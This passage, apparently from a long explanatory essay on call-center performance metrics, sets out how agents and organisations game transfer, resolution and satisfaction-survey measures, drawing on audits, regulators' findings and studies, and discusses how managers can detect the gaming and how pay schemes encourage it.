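A transfer can be worthwhile even if the agent could eventually have solved the problem. Suppose an agent who earns $20 an hour needs another 30 minutes, which would cost the center $10. An expert who earns $40 an hour can spend 15 minutes on the call for the same money, including the time the caller takes to explain everything again. If the expert needs only ten minutes, the transfer saves the center money and probably saves the caller time, provided the wait in the second queue is short. Dada and colleagues make the same point in their extended model, where agents who act purely in the firm's interest still transfer some callers, and how early they do so depends on how busy the agents and experts are.

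To judge a transfer, a manager can first check whether the caller had reached the right place. If she asked about a laptop and the menu had sent her to the desktop queue, the agent was correcting a routing mistake. Sen takes this approach with a Dell customer who contacted the company many times, repeatedly landed in the wrong queue and nearly always got a new agent. He attributes both problems to the design of the system and blames the agents only for failing to keep the customer informed.

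If the caller was in the right place, the second agent's work is a better guide than the first's to whether the transfer was necessary. The first agent could have helped if the second reset a password with a tool both agents had, but had no choice if the work required an account that only the second agent's team can open. If the second agent had to transfer the caller again, the first may have guessed wrong about where to send her.

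An agent who transfers a call he was equipped to handle may not have known how to solve the problem. ICMI suggests that managers ask whether someone who transfers far more than his colleagues lacks skill or will. Call records can help them tell which. An agent who doesn't understand a certain kind of request should transfer it at quiet times as well as busy ones, and less often after training. An agent protecting his score should transfer calls that are running long, whatever they are about. At the bank, a cluster of transfers shortly before the 85% mark, where the speed bonus ran out, would have been suspicious. A lack of skill might also explain why the highest transfer rates there didn't fall after the scorecard changed, since a deduction doesn't teach an agent how to fix a login.

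Some patterns that look like gaming have other causes. *Gatekeepers at work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2017) found that midwives in a maternity unit, who act as gatekeepers to specialists, referred more of their patients to specialists when each midwife had more patients. Agents who transfer more callers when the queue is long may likewise be trying to cope. Hathaway and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage transfers at such times to reduce waiting.

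Habit also affects transfers. Insurance Journal describes a study of 79,994 calls to a North American technology company's service center. The study found that agents tended to route calls the way they always had, partly because of whom they knew, even when the system recommended someone else. This usually wasted time and money, but it helped when the problem was especially difficult or the agent was an expert. A manager who saw an agent ignore the recommended route therefore couldn't assume that the choice was bad or selfish.

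Even conscientious experts sometimes refer the wrong people. *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2021) examined referral errors in more than 300,000 visits to an emergency department, where physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send her home. A few needless transfers are therefore weak evidence against an agent, though a rate far above that of colleagues with the same calls, tools and training is much stronger evidence.

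How an agent hands over a call may be a further clue. In a warm transfer, he stays on the line and explains the problem to the expert before leaving. In a cold transfer, he drops the caller into the next queue and she has to start again. Customers in a survey by Dada and colleagues strongly disliked cold transfers and preferred warm ones even when these meant a longer wait. But a warm transfer, unlike a cold one, adds to the first agent's handle time, so an agent who passes callers on to protect his average has a strong reason to transfer them cold. An honest agent measured on handle time has the same reason, so the clue is useful only where warm transfers are normal.

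The agent's own notes are less helpful. According to Sen, when a center judges agents only by how many cases they close in a day, some are tempted to transfer a call to another queue and mark the case as resolved. If the customer gives up waiting for the next agent and doesn't contact the company again within seven days, Dell's window for repeat contacts, the case stays recorded as a success.

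## Closing cases early and discouraging repeat calls

An agent can also raise his resolution rate without transferring callers. How he does this depends on whether the center measures resolution by his own report, a customer survey or the absence of a repeat call.

### Marking an unsolved case as solved

Where the agent's disposition code determines whether a call counts as resolved, he can pick the wrong one. The customer with the strange charge hangs up believing that somebody will look into it, and the agent chooses "resolved". In a milder version, he asks the finance department for a credit but closes the case before finance has acted, so his code may turn out to be true. A manager who reads only the codes can't tell either case from one the agent solved. American Banker's *First-Call Resolution Becomes Imperative* reports that companies in 2008 still relied mostly on cheap methods such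 as self-scoring, although they knew these were subjective.

The most complete public evidence of early closure comes from audits of 311 services, the phone lines and apps that residents of many North American cities use to report problems such as potholes or missed garbage collection. A phone agent typically records the request, and a city department does the work and closes the case, so the audits are mostly about departments. Departments have the same temptation to close cases early as an agent with a list of codes.

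Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023) reports that auditors found some Edmonton departments "closing tickets before actually completing them". The auditors suggested that staff might be trying to hit a performance indicator, which the departments they spoke to believed was the percentage of requests closed on time.

The trouble in Kansas City arose partly because each department's managers chose their own definition of "closed", according to City of Kansas City, Missouri's *The Accuracy and Validity of 311 Data Could Be Improved* (2015). Some closed a case when they created a work order, and others only when an inspector had verified the repair. A department that closes cases at the work order will look much faster than one that waits for the inspector, even if everybody in both is honest. Auditors in Calgary found a similar inconsistency in 2021,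 according to LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary 311* (2024). Residents there don't seem to hold it against the service, since 90% said in a spring 2024 survey that they were very or somewhat satisfied with it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes a pothole request that appeared online as completed although the crew hadn't filled the hole. The department recorded the reason, road construction, in an internal note that the resident couldn't see. Other residents, and staff in the five ward offices the auditors interviewed, described requests marked complete with no sign of work. The auditors collected more than 100 comments, largely by inviting people to send them. Annoyed residents were probably the most likely to reply, so the comments are good evidence that this happens in Chicago but don't reliably show how often.

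Some companies close cases early as a matter of policy. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that the mobile phone company Three had for over two years closed complaints without establishing that it had resolved them (*Own-initiative investigation into Hutchison 3G UK Limited (trading as Three)*, 2013). Three told staff to close a complaint that had reached a team leader if they failed to contact the customer in three attempts over five days. Higher up, a specialist team closed complaints unless the customer explicitly asked to take them further. Customers whose complaints were closed in these ways didn't get the letter, due after eight weeks, about their right to independent dispute resolution. Ofcom fined Three £250,000 for these and other breaches.

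Agents at IT service desks, which fix computer problems for a company's staff or its clients, can look faster without closing a case. Many desks stop the clock on a case while they wait for the user to supply information. An agent about to miss a deadline can set the case to "waiting for user", ask a question he doesn't need answered, and keep working while the clock is stopped.

Volvo's IT division in Belgium suspected that staff were abusing the "wait user" status to hide problems with resolution times. In 2013 it released the records of 7,554 incidents and asked outside analysts to investigate. Van Dongen, Weber and colleagues summarize the 12 resulting reports in *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*. Analysts from a software company found the practice prominent in certain support teams and products, while a Polish university team found only a little of it. Both could be right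 if a few teams accounted for most of the abuse. But analysts can't tell from a log of statuses and times whether a given question to the user was necessary, and a jury member warned that a team that looks slow may just have more complicated cases.

### Opening a new case instead of the old one

When a customer comes back with the same problem, the agent can reopen her case or start a new one. Reopening it shows that the first attempt failed. If he starts a new one, the old case stays resolved and the new one gets a fresh deadline. A charge that takes three calls to remove can appear in the records as three solved cases, for a resolution rate of 100%. (This works where the center counts reopened cases. It doesn't work where the software looks for repeat calls from the same customer.)

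The Dallas Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026) shows how much the two counts can differ. When a Dallas department can't deal with a request, it closes the request as complete, and a new one with a new deadline goes to another department or division. This happened to about 5% of requests over 18 months. In one of two cases the audit traced in detail, a request about the markings on a parking space, with a target of 10 business days, became five successive requests and took 25 business days before the city concluded that the property owner was responsible for the space. In the other, a request that ended with the delivery of a new trash cart also became five requests and took 20 days. The departments met nine of the ten deadlines in these two cases.

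Gaming is probably not the main reason employees close a request and open a new one when they transfer it. Managers told the auditors that the software makes it hard to reassign a request without creating a new one, so employees would do this even if nobody measured deadlines. The sanitation department also objected that 95.6% of its transfers involved eight types of request that need several steps by design. Of its 135,078 requests, 5.3% involved a transfer, so by its figures only about 300 transferred requests fell outside those eight types. Either way, the person waiting for a trash cart got two emails at each step, one about her request being closed and one about a new request being opened.

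British Gas, an energy supplier, had a rule with a similar effect. According to *Investigation into British Gas' compliance*, by the energy regulator Ofgem, the company would not reopen a complaint more than 28 days after closing it. A customer who discovered on day 29 that her bill was still wrong would presumably have had to start a new complaint, while the first stayed on file as closed. Ofgem fined the company £2.5 million for this and two other failures. British Gas called the ruling "totally disproportionate", according to BBC News' *British Gas fined £2.5m over complaint handling*. Here too the company set the rule, and an agent would have had to break it to reopen an old complaint.

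### Promises, delays and other channels

If the center asks customers whether their problem is solved, an agent can't answer for them. But the survey comes so soon after the call that he can get a yes by promising a credit, even if the credit never appears.

A repeat-contact window is harder to satisfy with a promise alone, since the customer may call again when she sees her next bill. But the agent can influence when she calls. Suppose a center handles 100 cases, of which 30 remain unsolved, and 20 of those 30 customers would call back within its seven-day window. Nobody else calls back. If u is the share of cases left unsolved, and r is the share of those customers who return within the window, then

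measured resolution = 1 − u × r

which here is 1 − 0.3 × (20 ÷ 30), or 80%. True resolution is 70%. The ten-point gap comes from the ten customers who gave up, went elsewhere or called too late.

Now the agents tell callers with unsolved problems to "give it ten days", and half of the 20 who would have called back within the window wait. The other ten still call back within it, so measured resolution rises to 90%. True resolution is still 70%, so the gap has doubled to 20 points.

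To reach 90% honestly, the agents would have to solve 15 of the 30 unsolved cases, assuming two thirds of the remaining 15 customers still called back. Persuading ten customers to wait is far less work. The figure may also rise slightly further in the second week. If those ten customers call on day eight or later, the system treats their calls as new cases. If agents solve these, the center has 110 cases with ten failures, or a resolution rate of about 91%.

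This is hard to police because "give it ten days" is often good advice. Some refunds take that long, and a customer who calls on day four will only hear the same thing. A manager can compare the wait an agent recommends with how long the process normally takes, and plot how many days pass before each agent's customers call back. If agents are gaming a seven-day window, callbacks should dip before the seventh day and rise just after it. Honest advice to wait ten days for a refund would produce a rise after day ten, whatever the length of the window.

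The evidence for this practice comes mainly from practitioners' accounts, which are thin. In *Your WEM Strategy Isn't Improving Engagement*, an article for the trade publication CX Today, Carter (2026) warns that scorecards can reward closure while hiding the customer's next contact. She gives no data and doesn't describe agents telling callers to wait. The arithmetic shows that a window rewards the practice, but not how many agents use it.

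An agent can also steer the customer's next contact to a channel that the center doesn't count. If the window covers only phone calls, a customer who goes to the website or sends an email looks the same as one whose problem is solved. The agent can do this without lying, by pointing out that the customer can do all this online.

The UK's Universal Credit helpline, which serves people claiming the country's main working-age benefit, became known for a similar practice. In Big Issue's *Universal Credit agents were pressured to get claimants 'off the phone'*, a former call-center employee says that managers advised him to use a "deflection script". A union representative told The Herald that the department told staff to use it to get people off the phone. The department denied ever having a policy of hurrying callers, and said its staff only reminded claimants of what they could do online. But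 in February 2019 the responsible minister promised that in future "there shouldn't be a deflection script strategy". A member of parliament quoted that promise back three months later in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit Helpline Debate* (2019), and said that, according to advisers at the charity Macmillan Cancer Support, the helpline often redirected people with cancer to the website.

If managers wrote the script, agents who read it out were following orders, and the managers may well have wanted to save staff time rather than improve a resolution rate. A center that measured resolution by repeat phone calls would still have counted each redirected caller as a success.

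### Leaving the hard cases to somebody else

All three ways of counting reward an agent for avoiding difficult problems. Suppose agents resolve 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. An agent with 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones resolves 72 easy cases and 8 hard ones, or 80%. If he gets rid of ten of the hard ones, he resolves 76 of 90, or 84%. If he gets rid of all twenty, he resolves 90%. He is no better at his job, and the center gains nothing, because the hard cases lower a colleague's rate instead.

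An agent can avoid difficult cases on the phone by transferring callers. He may not need to transfer emails and other written requests if the center lets agents choose from a shared queue. He can open a long, angry message, close it without replying, and take the password reset below it.

Whoever compiles the statistics can get the same effect by leaving cases out. Kansas City's statistics staff should have excluded all mowing cases from the reported results for May 2014, but they excluded only the late ones, which raised the city's on-time figure by five percentage points. Carelessness would explain this error, although it looks like gaming, and would also explain a later one that made results look worse. The staff forgot to allow for a public holiday that September, so three work groups missed a goal they would otherwise have met. The mobile operator Three spent about seven months of 2013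 using a narrower definition of "complaint" than the regulator's, so its complaint figures would have left out some grievances.

### Remedies, and the agents they blame

A center could require the customer to confirm that the problem is gone before it closes a case. Under that rule, Three could not have counted an unanswered phone call as the end of a complaint. But many satisfied customers never reply. Suppose an agent solves all 100 of his cases and 40 customers ignore the request to confirm. If the center counts silence as failure, he scores 60%. If it counts silence as agreement after five days, its rule is nearly the same as Three's.

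Some customers will also refuse to confirm that their problem is resolved, however well the agent handles the call. Eyl's *Repeat calls versus first-contact resolution* draws on his work with US and Canadian utilities, where complaints about high bills are among the most common calls. An agent can explain the bill and offer a payment plan, but he usually can't reduce it. During a power cut, he can tell the caller when the electricity should return, but she will probably still be without it when the call ends. Eyl also objects to basing pay on surveys with few responses. By chance alone, an agent who resolves 70% of his cases and gets 20 replies a month could score 50% in one month and 90% in another.

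When someone else has to finish the work, a call center can check a record of that work instead of relying on the customer to confirm that it was done. Edmonton's auditor recommended closing a request only after the city had resolved it, according to city councillor Rutherford's summary in *311*. In a follow-up to its audit, the City of Kansas City, Missouri described plans for a new system that would keep a request open as long as any linked work order was open. Staff there had also begun reviewing closed requests to check that departments had done the work. Sewell, Chattanooga's city auditor, recommended that the city's 311 center stop closing unfinished requests, but later listed the recommendation as not implemented.

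Keeping cases open makes the record more accurate, but an open case shouldn't count against the agent who took the call. In El Comercio de Colorado (2026), Denver's auditor explains that once 311 passes a case to another city agency, that agency does the work and closes the case, and 311 has no authority over it. If open cases did count against agents, one who took down the right address in two minutes would be marked down for an unresolved case every week that the road crew was behind schedule.

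Another remedy is to link a customer's contacts across phone, email and chat, so that sending her to the website no longer hides her second attempt. Matching contacts is difficult. Chicago's software combines duplicate reports using criteria such as an exact address match, but staff told the auditors that it frequently fails. Building inspectors and animal-control staff then close the extra reports as "no cause", which one resident said felt "like I'm being told I made something up". Looser matching would catch more true repeats, but it would also link one neighbor's new complaint to another's old one, so someone would be blamed for a failure that never happened.

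Even a perfect link shows only that the customer came back. American Banker describes how JPMorgan Chase investigated repeat calls to its credit card units. Agents were correctly sending disputed charges to a special desk, which received 10,000 such calls a week and wasn't staffed around the clock. Callers reached a voicemail and had to try again. If the bank had charged each repeat call to the first agent, it would have penalized people for following instructions, and most heavily those who worked when the desk was closed. (The account comes from a co-founder of the company that sold JPMorgan the analysis software, so he had reason to play up what it found.)

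A longer window is the simplest answer to agents who tell callers to wait. If the center in the example moves from seven days to 30, the ten customers who waited will count as repeat callers again. But suppose 5% of the customers whose problems were solved call about something else in any given week, and the center doesn't compare the reasons for calls. Over 30 days, about 14 of those 70 customers will call. The center then counts 34 failures, and measured resolution drops to 66%, below the true rate of 70%. A 30-day window is especially harsh at a company that bills monthly, because nearly every customer gets a new bill to call about before the window ends.

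American Banker also describes a man who called BNY Mellon's shareholder-services division at least six times a year to replace dividend checks worth $6 to $12, because he kept losing them. If he called about every two months, a repeat-call window of ordinary length would have missed the pattern, and each call would have counted as resolved at first contact. The division eventually flagged his account so that an agent could offer him electronic payment, which its agents previously had neither the training nor the script to do.

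Carter recommends that managers investigate a rise in repeat contacts before blaming anyone, and Eyl is wary of tying repeat calls to pay at all. Investigating takes time because somebody has to read or listen to both contacts and decide whether the first agent could have prevented the second. A center can do this for a sample of each agent's repeat calls and leave out those caused by a late delivery, an unstaffed desk or a case that reached the wrong team. In Kansas City, 455 of the cases closed in May 2014 had been transferred at least once, and some could have been overdue before the right team saw them. The city used its 311 data in some employees' evaluations.

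## Steering customer satisfaction surveys

A satisfaction score depends on which customers respond and what they answer. An agent can push callers toward higher ratings by telling them that anything below a 10 is a failure, saying that a low score will cost him his bonus, or offering a favor. He can also influence who responds by inviting only happy callers to take the survey or getting rid of unhappy ones before it starts.

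### Why an 8 is worth nothing

Pleading for a better rating works best where the center counts only top ratings. Suppose 100 customers rate an agent from 0 to 10, and 60 give him a 10, 25 an 8 and 15 a 3. His top-box score is 60% and his average is 8.45. If he persuades ten of the customers who would have given an 8 to give a 10, his top-box score rises to 70%, but his average rises only to 8.65. If he instead gets ten of the angry customers to give an 8 rather than a 3, his average rises to 8.95 and his top-box score stays at 60%.

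He gains even if the lukewarm customers refuse to go along, as long as they skip the survey. If ten of the customers who would have given an 8 ignore it, his top-box score is 60 out of 90, or 67%. American Banker's *When bankers lobby customers for praise, customer service loses* gives a first-hand account of a car salesperson explaining this to a customer. An uncompleted survey cost the salesperson nothing, but a score below 10 on any question cost them money. The customer, who could think of several things that weren't perfect, declined the survey.

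Car salespeople can lose a lot of money over survey scores. One told Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don’t Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015) that a customer who rated the dealership's snacks 8 out of 10 would cost them $100 of a $150 commission. Jones, who sold cars himself, writes in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* that dealerships often set a target of 95% or higher, and that the bonus for reaching it can exceed a third of a salesperson's earnings. A former sales manager told him that it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for one bad one. If the bad survey scored 20%, it would take 15 perfect ones to bring the average up to 95%.

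### Pleading, flattery and favors

The best account from a contact center is in the Los Angeles Times' *Customer surveys have taken over the world*. A former employee of Teleperformance, an outsourcing company, took billing calls for AT&T in Louisiana for $10 an hour. Callers who were upset with AT&T could express it only by giving the employee a poor rating, she said, and her colleagues learned tricks to protect themselves. One was to present a routine rebate, which every caller got, as a special perk. Agents didn't have to mention the survey to do this, so a manager searching the recordings for pleas for good ratings would have missed it. This is one person's testimony, and Teleperformance didn't respond to the newspaper.

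Other agents ask customers outright for a top score. PhoneArena's *Verizon rep literally begs for top feedback score from customer* describes a chat agent at the phone company Verizon who did this. An agent who conducts the survey himself can also press the customer for a higher score. In CMSWire's *Stop Survey Begging*, a healthcare provider's employee asked a man at the end of a phone call how he would rate the healthcare system. He said eight, and the employee replied, "Only an eight? Not a 10 today?"

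Shops and car dealers supply many more examples. Toister Solutions' *An Egregious Case of Survey Begging* describes a cashier who told every customer that a 10 would earn credit for the whole store and that "an 8 or less" would get her in trouble. The customer-service trainer who described her also knew of a store manager who offered 20% off for a perfect score. A business professor interviewed by the Los Angeles Times was offered free floor mats by a salesman in exchange for a good rating. A phone agent may be able to offer an account credit in the same way.

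An employee who asks a customer for a high score may be carrying out a manager's attempt to game the survey. The editor of Quirk's, a market-research magazine, got a drugstore receipt stapled to a photocopied slip that asked for "a score of a 9!" and had a blank for the employee's name. A cashier who hands out a slip like that is probably following orders. The head of a research firm told the magazine that the idea of asking for high scores could come from a clerk who wants recognition or from a manager, at any level, who wants a bigger bonus.

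### How far pleading raises scores

For its *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007), the car-reliability website TrueDelta asked about 7,000 members of its panel in the US and Canada about the survey that manufacturers send to new-car buyers. In 28% of the 1,728 responses, the dealer had asked for perfect scores, in 8% the dealer had begged, and in 2% the dealer had offered a gift. TrueDelta puts the share of dealers who tried to influence the survey at about 45%, but this includes those who asked for a chance to fix any problems before the buyer reported them. A dealer who then fixes the problem has earned the higher score, and Ensing points out in *Let me help you with that* that some people would call such a request good customer service.

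About 12% of the buyers who completed a manufacturer's survey admitted giving higher scores because of what the dealer had said, and 3% or slightly more gave lower ones. Overall, 36% gave perfect scores on every question, and the influence that buyers admitted to accounts for at most 12 percentage points of that. The true effect could be larger because, as TrueDelta notes, people don't like to admit that somebody influenced them. The sample wasn't random, and only 7% of the respondents were women.

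Comparing brands doesn't show whether asking for perfect scores raises them. BMW salespeople asked or begged for perfect scores in 63% of cases, and 67% of BMW buyers gave them. Nissan's salespeople asked or begged in 50% of cases, but only 23% of buyers gave perfect scores. Chrysler's did so in 19% of cases, and 43% of buyers gave perfect scores. Dealers may plead more because their scores are poor, which would hide any benefit from pleading. The BMW and Chrysler figures also come from fewer than 50 buyers each.

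An experiment found that asking for a good score can lower satisfaction. *The effect of requests for positive evaluations on customer satisfaction ratings* (Jones, Taylor and Reynolds, 2014) drew on the theory that people resist pressure on their choices. Participants who imagined a salesperson asking them for a positive evaluation rated their satisfaction at an average of 6.82 on a 9-point scale, compared with 7.23 among those who imagined no request, according to Dawn's *Resist temptation to ask customers for glowing reviews* (2014). However, nobody's pay depended on these answers. A real customer may think less of a salesperson who begs and still give the top score, especially as dealers can usually see who gave which score. The Los Angeles Times cites a 2019 study of an online labor marketplace by Filippas, Horton and Golden, in which ratings rose when raters knew that their answers weren't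 confidential and could lose somebody a future job.

Even a neutral mention of the survey may lower the score if it comes early. *Asking for Trouble*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that customers of a software-service center gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 when they knew in advance that they would be asked for feedback, and 4.2 when they didn't. Those who knew may have been looking for faults. An agent who mentions the survey only at the end of a call avoids this problem.

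None of these studies measures what happens when an agent pleads over the phone. Callers may find it easier to disappoint someone they can't see, so the effect could well be smaller than at a car dealership.

### Leaving unhappy callers out

An agent who controls the survey invitations can raise his score without pleading for good ratings. Suppose 70 of his 100 callers are happy, 30 are unhappy, and 20% of those invited respond. If everyone is invited, 14 happy and 6 unhappy callers reply, for a score of 70%. If the agent doesn't invite half of the unhappy callers, only 3 of them reply, and the score rises to 14 ÷ 17, or about 82%, with no change in service. To reach 82% with everyone invited, he would have to satisfy 12 of the 30 unhappy callers.

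More generally, as long as happy and unhappy callers are equally likely to respond,

measured score = h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × k)

where h is the share of callers who are happy and k is the share of unhappy callers who still get an invitation. The score reaches 100% when k is zero, however bad the service is, provided the agent has at least a few happy callers.

The response rate doesn't show that the agent skipped some invitations, because 17 replies to 85 invitations is still 20%. A manager would have to notice that the agent took 100 calls but sent only 85 invitations.

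The agent can also get the same score by encouraging happy callers to respond. If he invites everybody but persuades the happy callers to respond twice as often, 28 happy and 6 unhappy callers reply, and the score is again 82%. The response rate also rises from 20% to 34%, which many managers would welcome. In Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback*, Rob Markey, a consultant at Bain & Company, describes seeing a shop clerk use a marker pen to circle the survey invitation on some customers' receipts. She told those customers that she would get an award if they mentioned her by name, and left the other receipts alone.

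Selective invitation can bring a score closer to the truth. If unhappy callers are twice as likely to respond as happy ones, inviting everyone brings replies from 12 unhappy callers and a measured score of 54%. Leaving out half of the unhappy callers restores the true score of 70%. An agent who believes that only angry people fill in surveys may therefore think he is correcting an unfair score.

Phone agents can influence which callers are surveyed when they have to offer the survey themselves. In Contact Center Pipeline's *Survey Erosion*, the consultant Jay Minnucci writes that agents are unlikely to offer it when a call has gone badly. He also describes surveys that go only to callers whose cases are resolved. At the US tax agency, the IRS, phone representatives invited callers to take the survey and transferred those who agreed. They were still doing so when the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel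 recommended automating the invitation.

When surveys start automatically, an agent can avoid a bad rating by transferring an angry caller to someone else first. Toister Solutions describes a technical-support department where first-tier agents handled easy inquiries and earned a monthly cash bonus if their survey scores stayed above a certain level. They quickly learned to transfer upset customers to the second tier, so the customers rated second-tier agents instead. The department's overall score would not have improved, because the upset customers still received surveys. A manager would have to compare the two tiers' scores to detect this.

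An agent can also prevent the survey altogether. A US government fact sheet, *Post-Transaction Telephone Surveys*, describes surveys that start after the conversation but before the customer hangs up. A customer who hangs up first never hears the questions. *Gaming the Score* (Grayson, 2026), a paper for the research company Ipsos, describes agents who go out of their way to make upset callers end the call so that they miss the survey. When the survey comes later, by phone or email, an agent can prevent it by entering the wrong contact details. Markey reports a rumor that some branches of the car-rental company Enterprise changed a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers, which Enterprise treats as grounds for dismissal.

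Car dealers have even turned customers away. The former sales manager who spoke to Jones sometimes passed on a deal because he expected a terrible survey. Ferguson's *How to game Net Promotor Scores* repeats a calculation that shows why a salesperson may not want even a customer who is no more likely than others to give a poor score. If each buyer has a 70% chance of giving a good score, and the salesperson loses the bonus over a single poor one, a second sale in the same week cuts the chance of a bonus from 70% to 49%.

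A survey sample can be lopsided without anyone gaming it. TIGTA's *Toll-Free Customer Satisfaction Survey Results Should Be Qualified* (2000), an audit of the IRS's phone lines, found that the employees who chose calls for the survey didn't always follow the sampling method. They also generally stopped work at 5 p.m. and took weekends off, although the lines were open around the clock. People who call at night or on weekends may have different problems from other callers, so leaving them out could skew the results. The employees choosing the calls were mostly quality and program analysts, not the agents who answered them, and TIGTA didn't accuse them of favoring happy callers. TIGTA's *Customer Satisfaction Survey Results Are Not Used Effectively to Improve Taxpayer Services* (2024) found that two of the three IRS divisions it examined had not checked whether the taxpayers who answered their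 surveys differed from those who didn't.

### The dispute over pay

Bain & Company, which promotes the Net Promoter Score, blames employers for pleading by employees. One of its articles calls begging a symptom of "an ill-conceived system" and says that the first mistake is to link frontline pay to survey scores. *Net Promoter®, Pay and Predictable (but Unintended) Consequences*, by Markey and Reichheld, describes what usually follows. Employees criticize the metric, then explain away each low score, and eventually some start coaching customers. In the worst cases, their bosses help by finding ways to keep dissatisfied customers out of the survey database. Scores go up, but the improvement is "wholly illusory".

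Bain has an interest in this argument because it shares the trademark on the score with Reichheld, who invented it, and the argument blames pay schemes rather than the score. But others with no stake in Net Promoter reach a similar conclusion. Toister Solutions' *How to Stop Employees From Survey Begging* argues that a bonus for high scores rewards the employees who are best at begging. ICMI objects that survey bonuses are unfair because even the best agent may lose money over a faulty product.

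Markey writes that most companies should eventually include customer feedback in pay, down to frontline employees, once they have met certain conditions. Bain & Company's *Your best employees work for love not money* gives the example of St. George Bank in Australia, whose call-center agents believed they couldn't control many of customers' bad experiences. The bank's parent company first encouraged them to collect as many surveys as possible, and made the score part of their incentive pay only after a year. An agent who wants as many surveys as possible has a reason to invite unhappy callers too.

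Supporters of tying consequences to satisfaction scores argue that the scores change nothing otherwise. Jones sympathizes with salespeople but thinks that one who does a bad job deserves a bad survey. In 1998 Enterprise passed over an otherwise high-performing executive for promotion because his satisfaction scores were too low, and according to Becker, in *Head Out on the Highway*, the company's scores improved almost immediately once the measure had "teeth". The speed of the improvement doesn't show whether branches treated customers better or altered phone numbers, since they could start doing either overnight. Ensing, whose firm Maritz ran satisfaction surveys for carmakers, says, without giving figures, that manipulation is not rampant at Enterprise because management makes clear that it won't tolerate it.

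Ensing would keep paying for satisfaction, but he recommends penalties for manipulation, larger samples, and graduated rewards in place of all-or-nothing ones. Suppose an agent gets 20 survey responses a month and earns $300 if at least 90% of them are top ratings. With 17 top ratings he is at 85%, and one more is worth $300. If the center instead pays $10 for every point above 60%, up to 90%, one more top rating is worth $50. The agent at 85% then has much less reason to plead with customers. But a colleague at 65%, who had no reason to plead because he had no realistic chance of the $300, can now earn $50 by doing it.

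Neither Bain nor Ensing cites a comparison between agents paid on their survey scores and similar agents who aren't. The cases are strong evidence that bonuses encourage pleading, but they don't show whether bonuses also improve service, or by how much. An employer would need to know that before dropping the bonuses.

### Automatic invitations and software that scores every call

Whatever they decide about pay, employers can automate survey invitations so that agents don't control who gets them. Medallia's *Avoid agent intervention in voice surveys*, a guide from a survey-software vendor, lists which of the main contact-center systems can transfer a caller to the survey automatically. Most can, but in one the agent still has to transfer inbound callers. Medallia recommends comparing surveys with how the calls went, to see whether agents send only happy callers to the survey, and suggests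 rewarding agents who send a mix of happy and unhappy ones.

Centers don't have to survey everybody. According to Coppell's *How Often Do You Ask for a Post-Contact Survey?*, only 39.4% of contact centers ask for a survey after every interaction. Random selection is just as fair, and it keeps employees from knowing which customer will get an invitation, an advantage that SMG's *Gaming and manipulation of scores* describes in shops whose registers print invitations at random. If a phone system invites one caller in five and one in five of those responds, an agent has to plead with 25 callers for each response he hopes to influence.

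Automatic invitations close only some of the gaps. If the system sends a text or email after every call, including those that end abruptly, an agent can't keep an angry caller from being surveyed by getting her off the line. He can still avoid her rating by transferring her if the survey asks only about the last agent she spoke to. To catch false contact details, Ensing suggests looking for dealerships with unusually many invalid addresses and phone numbers, and a center could do the same for agents. He also suggests asking customers in the survey whether anyone tried to influence their answers. Pressured customers often mention it in their comments anyway.

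A more drastic solution is to stop relying on customers to respond. Laird, who runs a company that sells automated scoring, says in *The Survey Delusion* that only one customer in 20 completes a post-call survey. At that rate, an agent who takes 400 calls a month is judged on about 20 of them. Software can score all 400 from the conversations, and Tethr, which sells such software, argues that this removes the bias from customers choosing whether to respond. The argument is sound, within limits. In the example with 100 callers, the agent would have nothing to gain by withholding invitations from 15 of them. Pleading would also become riskier, because the software could search the recordings for it.

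But a score based on the conversation rewards agents for whatever the software detects. If it gives credit for an apology and a calm ending, an agent can provide both without removing the disputed charge from the customer's bill. There is still no good evidence on whether agents do this. A center could test for it by continuing to survey a small random sample of callers without tying the results to pay. If the software's scores rose while the survey results stayed flat, agents would probably have learned what the software rewards. Contact Center Pipeline (2025) recommends combining surveys with AI analysis of what customers say unprompted, though to get a fuller picture of customers' experience rather than to catch agents gaming the score.

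## What happens when several targets are combined

An agent scored on several metrics can hurt one by gaming another. If he pleads with callers for a 10 on the survey, his calls get longer. If he hangs up on a caller to keep the call short and the system surveys her anyway, he gets a terrible rating. Managers who favor a balanced scorecard, which weights speed, transfers, resolution and satisfaction together, hope that these losses will cancel out the gains and make gaming pointless.

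### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of pay for several tasks. It starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, writing and speaking, which the tests didn't cover.

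In the model, an agent divides his attention between tasks. Suppose he gives t₁ units of attention to speed and t₂ to solving problems. The center pays him

pay = β + α₁ × measured speed + α₂ × measured solutions

where β is a fixed wage and α₁ and α₂ are the rates for each result. Attention costs him C(t₁ + t₂) in effort, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. He adds attention to a task until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so if he works at both tasks,

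α₁ = α₂ = cost of one more unit of attention

The pay rates for speed and solutions must be equal for the agent to work on both, because a unit of attention takes him the same effort on either task. If one task pays more, he drops the other. If the center can't measure solutions, the pay rate for them, α₂, is zero, and he stops trying to solve problems as soon as there is any reward for speed, however small.

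The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, and that an agent on a fixed wage doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he will follow a manager's request to put solutions first. They use the same reasoning to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. The homeowner can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to put less effort into both.

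Real agents are unlikely to switch so completely. A more general version of the model, still with solutions unmeasured, gives the best rate for speed as

α₁ = (B₁ − s × B₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

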